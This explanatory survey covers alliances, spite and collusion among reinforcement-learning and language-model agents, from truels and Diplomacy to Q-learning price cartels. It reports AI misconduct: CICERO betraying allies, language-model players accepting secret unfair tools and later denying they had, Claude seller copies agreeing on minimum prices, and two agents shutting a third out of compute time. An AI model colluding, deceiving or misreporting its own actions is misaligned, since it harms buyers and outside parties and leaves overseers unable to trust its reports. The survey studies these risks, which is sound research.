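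Deaths were spread fairly evenly among self-interested learners, but among agents trained with the random weights and high uncertainty, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent. Two agents had learned to keep the food and mostly exclude the third. Average reward rose and total deaths fell, so the agents had become more cooperative by those measures, which don't show how the deaths were distributed.

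The alliances in Oasis formed slowly, with every 1,000 training iterations taking about 3.8 million episodes, and they controlled the food less consistently than agents that Baker trained as a fixed team of two. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) develops the related idea that agents need practice with varied partners. Agents trained against a mixed pool learned to work out what kind of opponent they faced and then to cooperate, whereas agents trained without one ended up defecting. The experiments use a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, so they don't test whether such agents would also join forces against a third.

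### Alliances that form and teams that are assigned

When two agents attack a third, they may have formed an alliance, or the designer may have made them a team. One way to tell is to check whether either agent could increase its training reward by deserting the other. If neither could, their cooperation is no evidence that agents can solve an alliance dilemma.

*Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems* (Wang, Das and Millard, 2023) describes TripleSumo, a simulated wrestling game in which two of three four-legged robots were assigned to the same team. One robot, Bug, had to help its teammate, Ant, push the third, Spider, out of the ring. Bug received 500 points if Spider fell and lost 400 if either Bug or Ant fell. Bug received smaller rewards for moving toward Spider and pushing it back, and also earned points when Ant advanced.

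The researchers had trained Ant and Spider beforehand, so only Bug learned during the three-way matches. In testing, the team's average result stayed between 0.15 and 0.47, with a win counted as +1, a loss as −1 and a timeout as 0. Bug, the weakest of the three, had learned to be useful to Ant but not to choose it as a partner, and the penalty of 400 for Ant's fall left Bug no reason to turn against it. Wang and colleagues leave free choice of partners to future work.

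Rewarding agents for harm to one particular agent can also make them a team. *Winning at Any Cost* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2021) uses a three-player version of rock-paper-scissors. A lone winner gets 2 and the losers get −1 each, while two joint winners get 0.5 each and the loser gets −1. If all three choose the same move or all choose different ones, nobody scores. The researchers trained two agents on the negative of the third agent's reward, simplified to +1 whenever it failed to win and −1 whenever it won. Because the game is zero-sum, the negative of the third agent's reward equals the sum of the other two's, so rewarding both agents for its losses is the same as giving them a shared team reward.

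The two agents could hurt the third by always choosing different moves from each other, which denied it the 2-point win. Their advantage began to appear after about five episodes and was clearest between episodes 20 and 40. After that, average game rewards usually returned to zero. In a few runs the advantage lasted, with one agent repeating a move while its partner chose the move that loses to it.

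Suppose those moves are rock and scissors, and the third agent plays at random. On average, the third agent loses 1/6 of a point per round, the agent playing rock gains 5/6, and its partner loses 2/3. An agent trained on its own score would learn to avoid the partner's role, but this partner's training reward doesn't count its own losses. A third agent could also easily beat the arrangement by learning to play rock every time, which would gain it 0.5 points per round.

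Sharing only part of the reward can be enough. In the earlier example, where the attacker loses 1 and the bystander gains 3.5, an agent would attack alone if it valued its partner's training reward at more than 2/7 of its own. Baker's agents fall between the two kinds of case. They had individual rewards when tested, so they could have gained by deserting, but they had trained on randomly assigned teams. Their pairs in Prisoner's Buddy were also more stable when training divided the agents into separate groups than when it mixed everyone's rewards together.

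Several recent papers study "coalitions" that are assigned. In *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), units on one side of a StarCraft battle split into groups, some drawing enemy fire while others attack, but they all stay on the same team. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which tests a way to detect coalitions, puts twelve agents into three groups and rewards each group's members for choosing the same action. After 10,000 episodes, two agents swap groups and have to learn to coordinate with new partners.

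*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) replaces fixed teams with degrees of kinship. Each agent has artificial genes and values another's reward in proportion to the share of genes they have in common. An agent can be half related to two others that are unrelated to each other, and might be an ally of both while they compete. The experiments test only pairwise Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which agents cooperated when their kinship exceeded the ratio of the reward a cooperator gives up to the reward its partner gains. Kinship ranges from 0 to 1, so no agent gains directly from another's loss.

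In biology, *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* considers how harming one individual can benefit others nearby. Spite can evolve only if the attacker can direct harm at individuals less related to it than those who benefit. The equivalent for learning agents would be a positive weight on allies and a negative one on the victim. The three-agent calculation is still a prediction, because none of the experiments described here both puts an equal harm weight on each rival in a mixed-motive game and lets three agents choose their allies.

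### When the victim is gone

While all three agents remain, an ally's main incentive to defect is to skip its turn. Attacking its partner would lower its reward as much as attacking the victim. If the victim is eliminated, the average includes only the partner, and attacking the partner can raise the attacker's reward. With λ = 1, c = 3 and d = 4, an attack on the former ally changes the attacker's training reward by −3 + 4 = +1, compared with −1 for an attack on the victim when there were three agents.

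Both survivors now have a reason to attack each other, because the two-player threshold applies again and betrayal increases an agent's training reward when c is below λd. If both attack, each loses 7 points of game reward and neither gains any training reward. This result depends on how the program handles eliminated agents, which a designer might not notice. If the program keeps the victim in the average with a reward of zero, the weight on the surviving partner stays at λ/2, and attacking that partner still doesn't increase the attacker's training reward.

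An agent that can foresee betrayal may prefer to keep the victim alive. Game theorists have studied this problem in the truel, a duel with three participants. *Quantum two and three person duels* notes that if all three are perfect shots, none wants to fire, because whoever shoots one opponent becomes the other's target. In another case, Alice hits a third of the time, Bob two-thirds of the time, and Charles always. Bob and Charles do best to shoot at each other, because each would rather face Alice, the weakest shot, in the final duel.

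If they shoot in the order Alice, Bob, Charles and Alice deliberately misses her first shot, she survives about 40% of the time, Bob 38% and Charles 22%. Like the bystander in the three-agent example, Alice gains from a fight between the other two, and Charles becomes a target because he is the strongest. Amengual and Toral similarly conclude in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* that the fittest does not necessarily survive.

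In Oasis the victim always comes back, so the allies never reach a final duel. But Baker points out that if one ally is injured while driving off the third agent, its partner might do better to side with the third agent, which returns at full health. Deaths were concentrated on one agent, which suggests that many alliances lasted despite this incentive.

In games with a single winner, every alliance must eventually end. *So Long Sucker* (2024) analyses a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues invented in 1950, in which only the last surviving player wins. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained agents on a version without negotiation. The agents earned about half the maximum reward, and the researchers conclude that the agents struggled with coalitions. But the reward the paper describes is mostly for making legal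 moves, with more for early ones and a penalty for illegal ones, so an agent could score well without learning when to form or break an alliance.

The board game Diplomacy provides better evidence of betrayal. Its seven players begin with roughly equal strength and need allies to advance. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) explains that alliances break down because only an individual can win. Meta's CICERO, which combined a language model with strategic planning, played the game against people. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey that examined transcripts of CICERO's games, found that it systematically betrayed its allies once the alliances no longer helped it win, although its developers said it would never intentionally attack them.

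Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied broken promises among artificial Diplomacy players in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. Agents that could agree on joint plans outperformed agents that couldn't, but they were vulnerable to partners that broke the agreements. Breaking agreements gave a much smaller advantage when agents were inclined to punish partners for it.

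## Does the power to punish help agents collude?

The Diplomacy experiments suggest that the power to harm a partner can hold an agreement together, including one made at somebody else's expense. But a harm term weakens such an agreement, because an agent that always gains from its partner's losses gains more by breaking the agreement and loses less when the partner retaliates. We can calculate both effects in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

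### Retaliation in a repeated game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma given earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player follows a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever.

With a harm weight of λ, a player's training reward is 3(1 − λ) per round while both cooperate. If it defects, it gets 4 once and 1 − λ in every later round. Defecting therefore gains it 1 + 3λ immediately and costs it 2(1 − λ) in each round that follows. With a discount factor of γ, the later losses add up to 2(1 − λ)·γ/(1 − γ), and cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

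γ ≥ (1 + 3λ) / (3 + λ)

| Harm weight (λ) | Immediate gain from defecting | Loss in each later round | Lowest γ that supports cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 3.25 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The harm term raises the temptation to defect, because defecting takes 3 points from the partner. It also makes retaliation milder, because when both players defect, each loses 2 points per round compared with cooperating but is rewarded for the other's loss. At λ = 1 the loss and the reward cancel out, so retaliation has no effect.

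Patient agents could still cooperate at high harm weights. At γ = 0.99, the condition holds until λ reaches about 0.98. But the condition shows only that two grim-trigger players would have no reason to stop cooperating. Learners might not find such a strategy, and the self-interested learners in Baker's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always defected.

Now suppose λ is 0 and the players have a weapon that lowers a defector's payoff by a further x in every later round. The lowest γ that supports cooperation falls from 1/3 to

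1 / (3 + x)

At x = 2, it is only 0.2. So a stronger punishment can support cooperation between less patient agents, provided the punisher would carry it out.

### Threats that an agent would carry out

Permanent defection is a credible threat because defecting is the best reply to a partner that defects. A threat to use a costly weapon is less credible, because once the partner has defected, firing cannot undo the damage and a self-interested agent saves the cost c by not firing. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes the economist Dilip Abreu's solution, which is to treat a failure to punish as another violation that restarts the punishment.

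A harm term would also make the threat credible, since an agent with λ above c/x gains by firing. But it gains just as much by firing at a partner that has cooperated. If the partner loses x whatever it does, x no longer affects its choice, and the lowest γ returns to (1 + 3λ)/(3 + λ). Both players are then worse off and no more likely to cooperate. To deter defection, an agent has to harm defectors and spare cooperators, but a constant harm weight gives it no reason to treat them differently.

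### Sellers that gain from each other's losses

When the agreement is a price cartel, its failure is good news for buyers. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of a − Q, where Q is their total output, and each unit costs k to make. If firm 1 subtracts λ times its rival's profit from its own, its training reward is

u_1 = (a − k − q_1 − q_2) · (q_1 − λ·q_2)

where q_1 and q_2 are the two firms' outputs. Firm 1's best output satisfies

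a − k − 2q_1 − (1 − λ)·q_2 = 0

and if both firms have the same λ, each produces

q = (a − k) / (3 − λ)

With a = 14 and k = 2, the results are:

| λ | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 46.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 72 |

(Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.)

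At λ = −1, each firm values its rival's profit as much as its own, and together they charge the monopoly price. At λ = 0, each firm cares only about its own profit, which is standard Cournot competition. At λ = 1, the price falls to the cost of production. A harm term between sellers can therefore protect buyers, because a seller hurts its rival's profit by producing more, which lowers the price.

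It also makes a cartel harder to sustain. Suppose the firms agree to share the monopoly output and return permanently to the outputs in the table if either cheats. The cartel then holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.53 at λ = 0, 0.61 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 1.

A firm might even adopt a harm term to raise its own profit. If only firm 1 has λ = 1, it produces 6 units, and its self-interested rival maximizes its own profit by cutting back to 3. Firm 1 then earns 18 instead of 16, while its rival earns 9. As in Chicken, aggression helps if the opponent yields, but if both firms adopt the same harm term, neither makes a profit. The advantage also depends on the firms competing through output. If they competed on price, the rival would usually respond to a price cut by lowering its own price, which would hurt the aggressive firm as well.

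### Q-learning sellers

Sellers that aren't rewarded for harming rivals are more worrying for buyers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. Each agent's reward was its own profit, so a price cut that harmed the rival by taking some of its customers earned the agent nothing beyond the extra sales.

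The sellers chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. They remembered only the two prices from the previous period, which gave 225 possible situations and 3,375 Q-values for each seller to learn. They began by choosing prices at random and did so less and less often. A session ended once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the profit gain

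Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the main experiment Δ was 85%, and it stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied the speed of learning and the amount of exploration. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The sellers could not exchange messages, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

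To find out why the sellers did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The competitive price was about 1.47. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that was forced to cut its price lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

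Patience and memory also mattered. At a discount factor of 0.35, Δ fell to 16%, and about 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the list. Sellers with no memory, which could not respond to a price cut, made only modest gains. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to collude by punishing deviations.

The sellers never learned a grim trigger. With random exploration, one of them would eventually cut its price by accident and start a price war that neither could easily end. However, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-values support a grim trigger, as well as a more forgiving strategy in which firms return to the competitive price after a deviation and then gradually raise prices again.

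### Could this happen in a real market?

With intermediate settings, learning took about 850,000 periods per session on average, or roughly eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes. Prices began to rise well before that, but a firm is unlikely to let an algorithm experiment on its customers for years.

Firms could train their algorithms in a simulation first, but the algorithms would then have to collude with rivals they had never trained against. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. With further learning, Δ recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

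Slow learning offers less protection against collusion if a firm can write the punishment rule itself. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) used an already trained algorithm because Q-learning would be too slow in a live market. The algorithm had learned to respond to a price cut by charging the competitive price for one period and then returning to the higher price. A firm could program that rule directly.

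### Is the price war really a punishment?

High prices alone do not prove that sellers punish each other. A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged, so it may never learn that a lower price would have earned more. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise several studies that raise this objection. In one, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted sellers reached the competitive price if they also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged. In another, Hansen and colleagues obtained high prices from algorithms that could not punish anyone.

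In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that Asker and colleagues' sellers explored mechanically, whereas sellers that explore at random learn to collude genuinely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, stopped all learning and tested the sellers' strategies.

The price war appeared again. But it also followed when the researchers forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, a result they credit to earlier work by Epivent and Lambin. The other seller responded by lowering its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that a punishment rule may react to any departure from the agreed price, so this result alone doesn't settle whether the price war is punishment.

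In 89% of pairs, prices eventually returned to the same level or cycle from every possible starting point. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions, and took it as evidence that sellers had learned to restart cooperation after a disruption. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude instead that if prices return from every starting point, their return after a price cut is weak evidence that the sellers were punishing it.

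The researchers also matched the sellers with a program that followed a grim trigger strategy. It would charge a cooperative price until a seller undercut it, but 77% of the sellers did so within four periods and never re-established cooperation. This shows that they had not learned a general lesson about punishment. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a familiar partner, because they coordinated badly with strangers in general. When the researchers paired sellers from different training runs, an index of collusion that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

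The strongest evidence against deterrence comes from sellers facing their original partners. A single-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, consistent with the 2020 result. But a seller that knew its partner's strategy and could plan any sequence of prices would have increased its discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In five more pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain was still 10.4%.

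High prices can persist despite this because neither seller finds the profitable plan before it stops exploring. The price wars may discourage simple price cuts, but they are too weak to deter a seller that plans well. This doesn't explain why short-sighted sellers charged so much less in the 2020 experiments, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only patient sellers.

Other learning methods can produce weak punishments too. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports price wars that vary much less between training runs than those of the original Q-learners. But in about a fifth of the runs where a deviation was profitable, the rival punished it too mildly to remove the profit, and further learning did not make the punishment stronger.

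### Learners that cannot collude

Some learning methods rule out this kind of collusion. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) call agents "domination-avoiding" if they stop using an action when a single alternative would have earned more in almost every past round.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. In hindsight, defecting is therefore the better choice in every round of any history, so a domination-avoiding agent almost always defects.

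Sellers rule out prices in a similar way. If the highest available price is well above the competitive one, a slightly lower price earns more whatever the rival charges, so both sellers almost stop using the highest. They then almost stop using the second-highest price for the same reason, and so on. They also abandon very low prices, because a seller charging one would earn more by raising it. Nisan and Zerah prove that in the type of market Calvano and colleagues used, two domination-avoiding sellers eventually charge within two price steps of the competitive price almost all the time.

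Many standard learning methods are domination-avoiding, including fictitious play, in which an agent best-responds to the average of its rivals' past actions. Memory alone doesn't disqualify an agent, which can keep a separate record for each pair of previous prices and still be domination-avoiding.

Minimising external regret, a more familiar guarantee, is not enough to prevent collusion. An agent that minimises external regret does at least as well on average, in the long run, as if it had always charged the best single price. Nisan and Zerah construct learners that meet this standard and still sustain arbitrarily high prices in a market where every customer must buy from one of the two sellers.

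The proof doesn't apply to Q-learners because they count future rewards. A price cut may raise profit now but lead both sellers to charge less later, so a patient Q-learner can learn to avoid it. A domination-avoiding agent judges prices only by what they earn immediately, so the threat of later punishment can't deter it from cutting prices. It would be a safe choice for a regulator worried about cartels, but it also couldn't cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperation hurts nobody.

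### Envy as a conditional harm term

Punishment can also protect a shared resource. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents with the fairness term introduced earlier:

u_i = r_i − α · (average of the others' leads over i) − β · (average of i's leads over the others)

If another agent is doing better, an agent's lead over it counts as zero. Because agents earn rewards at different times, the researchers compared running totals of their rewards, with older rewards counting for less.

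In a single round, an agent behind everyone else has a training reward of (1 + α)·r_i − α·(the others' average). Dividing by 1 + α gives a harm weight λ of α/(1 + α), which is 0.83 at α = 5, one of the values that worked best. If the agent is ahead of everyone, the harm term disappears, and any positive β gives it a small reason to help the others.

Agents could fine each other with a beam that took 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. In a hypothetical two-player version where α is 5, an agent one apple behind would receive a penalty of 5. Firing the beam would remove this penalty and take only 1 point from the agent, so it would gain by fining its rival the equivalent of 50 apples over a one-apple lead.

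In a similar harvest game, a single agent with this aversion to being behind was enough to make a group of five harvest sustainably. Agents that picked too many apples got ahead, so the envious agent fined them at about the right time. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, effective policing did not develop. Even when policing was effective, the group lost a lot of reward to fines.

Envy did not help in Cleanup, where agents must remove waste from a river so that apples can grow. Hughes and colleagues point out that fining an agent for staying in the orchard doesn't make cleaning the river more attractive. Aversion to being ahead worked better. When all five agents in a group had it, two regularly cleaned the river, and the group solved the problem without losing reward to fines.

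A further test shows that envious agents punish other players for having more, as well as for acting selfishly. Two players collected apples in separate rooms, one of which started with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player could press a button that destroyed the other's remaining apples, with no benefit to itself. Self-interested agents did not press it, but envious ones did, although the richer player had done nothing wrong. In a market, an envious seller would attack any rival that was earning more, even one that had kept to an agreed price.

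An agent may also misjudge who is ahead. Mohamed and colleagues trained agents to estimate other agents' rewards from their behaviour. These estimates were least accurate in a harvest game, partly because the beam's large penalty dominated them.

### Agents built to punish

The Diplomacy agents punished broken promises rather than success. Kramár and colleagues let players make agreements about the next turn, either promising not to attack each other or specifying each player's exact moves. When the agreements were binding, players that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as players that couldn't.

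When agreements weren't binding, simple promise-breakers won almost three times as often as players that always kept their word. Once most players retaliated against broken promises, simple promise-breakers won less often than honest players. A promise-breaker optimised to play against retaliators did best by almost never breaking an agreement, though it still had a slight advantage.

These sanctions worked because the designers had built them in. Retaliating sets back the agent that does it, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of retaliating agents was not completely stable when its members could learn. This is the credibility problem from the repeated game, in which an agent avoids that setback by letting a violation pass. Only one player can win outright, so agents that keep their agreements with each other also reduce everyone else's chances.

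Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, also built punishment into their agents, but let them learn what to punish:

1. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. If the network gives an action a higher probability than it would have by chance, the agent counts it as a defection.
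2. The agent fines defections, and the more harmful the action appears, the larger the fine.
3. If the other agent continues to defect, the agent punishes it less often to avoid wasting reward.

In most experiments, punishing another agent reduced the punisher's reward by as much as the target's. A fixed formula decided the punishments, while the agent's policy controlled only its ordinary moves, so the agent could not learn to preserve its own reward by leaving defectors unpunished.

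In a public goods game, five agents each decided whether to contribute 1 point to a pool, which the game tripled and divided equally. A contributor got back 0.6 of its own point, a net loss of 0.4. If the other four agents each fine a non-contributor δ, contributing is the better choice when 4δ exceeds 0.4, or δ exceeds 0.1. In the simulations, agents cooperated fully at every punishment cost tested once δ reached 0.3. When δ was 0.2, they did so only if punishing cost no more than 0.4.

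Most of the gain came from identifying defections correctly. In the Coin Game, each of two agents earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. The pair's total reward was 24.6 with the trained network and 0.01 when the researchers replaced it with an untrained one. Removing the third step made almost no difference when the agents played each other, because they soon stopped defecting. Against an opponent that always defected, however, an agent without this step kept giving up reward to impose useless fines.

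Tang and colleagues also tested a method called CNM, which adds a reward for punishing. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Because punishing earned its own reward, the agents had a reason to punish even when neither had defected, and neither could avoid a fine by cooperating.

The adaptive method avoids this failure, but it treats any action that lowers the punisher's own reward as defection. If two sellers could fine each other, a price cut by either would count as defection, so the method would give each a reason to keep its prices high. Tang and colleagues tested it only in games where the players' cooperation could not harm an outside party.

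## Do language-model agents attack and collude in the same way?

Most of the agents described so far learned a game by playing it many times, and their training reward shaped what they did. Researchers usually don't train language-model agents on the game. They explain the rules and the goal in a prompt, and the model chooses its moves using what it learned beforehand, largely from human writing. A harm term can appear as an instruction to hurt a rival or as a scoring rule under which a rival's loss helps the agent, or it can be absent.

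Like learning agents, language-model agents attack and collude when it helps them. But they can reach agreements within a few rounds, and different wording can change their behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. None of the experiments below gave agents a numerical harm weight. One used a purely competitive game, and in the others harming somebody was either useful for another goal or merely possible.

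### Accepting an unfair advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether a model would agree to collude when refusing carried no penalty. They offered one of four players a secret tool, either a private message channel or a strategic hint. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. A player that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner separately agreed to join.

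Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then rewrote the offer in neutral terms. It still gave the pair private, exclusive access, but it no longer called the tool unfair or used adversarial language. They later made both kinds of offer to four newer models:

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, called unfair | Hint, neutral wording |
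|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The tool does the same thing under either description, so an agent that cared only about its score would have no reason to treat the two offers differently. The formula for when an attack is worthwhile includes the cost, the loot and the harm weight, but not the attack's description.

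A model that accepts a neutrally worded offer may not realise that the tool is unfair, so accepting it doesn't prove intent, but the other players are no better off. The two models that had refused were not simply accepting everything under the neutral wording, since they accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time.

A second objection is that a player may treat anything the game's designer offers as part of the rules. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the designer from the unfair offer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell to 52% and Qwen2.5-7B's to zero. The other eight models that had accepted the standard offer still accepted the channel at least 96% of the time, and all ten accepted the hint every time.

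The researchers also removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, the closest thing in the prompt to a training reward. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's to 24%. The eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, behaved as before. An explicit ethical warning had a stronger effect, reducing acceptance among the larger models to 0–16%, but three of the four smallest models still accepted the hint more than half the time.

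Accepting a hint offer created an alliance only if the chosen partner also agreed. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97% of the offers it accepted, and Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active hint. The other players were safe because GPT-4.1 chose its partner badly, but an agent that could ask again might have found a willing one.

An agent's own account is also weak evidence of what it did. In 456 follow-ups with the newer models, agents denied 72 times that they had accepted a tool when the record showed they had.

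### Two players against the rest

Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, play two games to see how the tools affected the other players. In Liar's Bar, a player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. The game is purely competitive, so eliminating one player helps all the others.

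With the private channel, the colluders' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their 1,869 messages contained a pact not to challenge each other.

Nothing enforced these pacts, but the agents mostly kept their promises not to challenge. In the Gifting game, by contrast, the independent learners never became reliable partners for one another without contracts. The comparison is loose, because letting a bluff pass may hurt an agent less than giving away a chip that its partner could use to win.

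The second game was a text version of Cleanup, the game with the orchard and the river. A player can freeze an adjacent player for five steps, a sixth of a 30-step game. As in Gathering, harming other players is useful even when the reward has no harm term.

After the tools became active, the outsiders almost stopped cleaning the river or firing, and their scores largely stopped rising. Repeated freezing would explain this, because a frozen player can't clean or fire. The colluders kept earning points.

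Zeng and Rudzicz measured how evenly the players shared the total score, with 1 meaning that everyone had the same:

| Game | No secret tool | Private channel | Strategic hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

If two of the four players split all the points evenly, the measure would be 0.5. If scores were equal within each pair, the 0.670 in Cleanup would mean that the two colluders held 83% of the points. On the same assumption, the better-off pair would have held 56% without a tool.

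The channel gives better evidence of collusion than the hint does, because the agents wrote their own messages in it. In Liar's Bar, the hint told the pair to challenge the other players and not each other, so agents that accepted it were following instructions. The results come from three random seeds per condition, and they don't show whether the larger models that accepted the tools would have used them as effectively.

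### Sellers that can talk

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three language-model agents sold identical goods that cost 10 each to supply. In each of ten rounds, every seller posted a price and could send the others a short message. The cheapest seller made the sale and kept the difference between its price and 10. Sellers tied for the lowest price split the profit. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own profit and did not mention coordination.

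If all three sellers charge 15, each earns about 1.67 per round. A seller that charges slightly less earns almost 5 once, but nothing afterwards if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. With three or more rounds left, sharing the sale is therefore at least as profitable as undercutting. In the last two rounds undercutting is more profitable, and sellers that foresee this have a reason to start undercutting earlier.

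Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose gradually over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. They ran each of three versions of the prompt five times:

| Prompt | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Rules and goal only | 1 of 5 |
| Added advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice and a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

Four of the fifteen runs were collusive. The researchers suggest that the persona made collusion more likely, but the evidence is weak. If the persona had no effect and three of the ten runs with long-term advice were collusive, all three would fall under the same prompt by chance one time in six.

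Their test is also less strict than their definition of collusion, which requires prices that earn the sellers more than competition would, supported by responses that make it unprofitable for any seller to deviate. A rising price doesn't show how the other sellers would respond to a price cut, or whether the prospect of that response keeps sellers from cutting prices. The researchers could have tested this by forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did with their Q-learners.

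Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar pricing game between copies of the company's Claude models. The game had three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

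The Q-learners learned slowly, which gave buyers some protection from them. Language models don't need to discover by trial and error that price wars are costly, because people have written about it at length. A firm could therefore put a language-model agent straight into a market.

Without the private channel, the sellers still matched one another's prices exactly by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are evidence of collusion only if they stay well above the wholesale price of 10. Identical sellers competing fiercely would also end up with matching prices, close to 10.

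Communication doesn't always help agents cooperate, either. Anthropic found that when copies of the same model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could message each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

### An alliance over computer time

When all the sellers form a cartel, none of them is a victim. Huang and colleagues also built a setting in which two agents could gain by shutting out a third. Agents A, B and C shared one graphics processor, and each had a job with two stages, lasting six and four hours. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and each later hour cost $150. Each agent started with $180 and received $500 for finishing its first stage. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

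If nobody uses this power, the three first stages take 18 of the 20 cheap hours, leaving too few for a second stage. Each agent then has $500, but a second stage now costs $600, so nobody can finish. If A and C instead keep moving each other ahead of B, their two jobs use exactly 20 cheap hours and both finish. B can't begin, because its first stage would now cost $900. The prompts didn't reward the agents for B's failure, but A and C could both finish only by taking B's turn.

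In four of six trials, A moved C to the front after its own first stage. It never did this for B, which was next in line anyway. C helped A in return in four trials and helped B in the other two. When helping was free, A and C tended to form an alliance and use up the cheap hours.

When each use cost $80, the alliance ended when A had finished its job. Helping C again would have cost A money and gained it nothing, so C completed only its first stage, a result that resembles the alliance dilemma.

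In explaining its choices, A sometimes wrote that it wanted an ally. In other trials it noted that its profit would be the same either way, and that helping C "introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me". This resembles the behavior of the bidders described earlier who harm rivals only when doing so doesn't reduce their own profit. But an agent may expect to benefit later from unsettled competitors, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice, so this isn't proof of spite.

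### Three agents, one software project

Anthropic also studied open conflict between agents. Its researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. The agents worked for up to four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model they tested.

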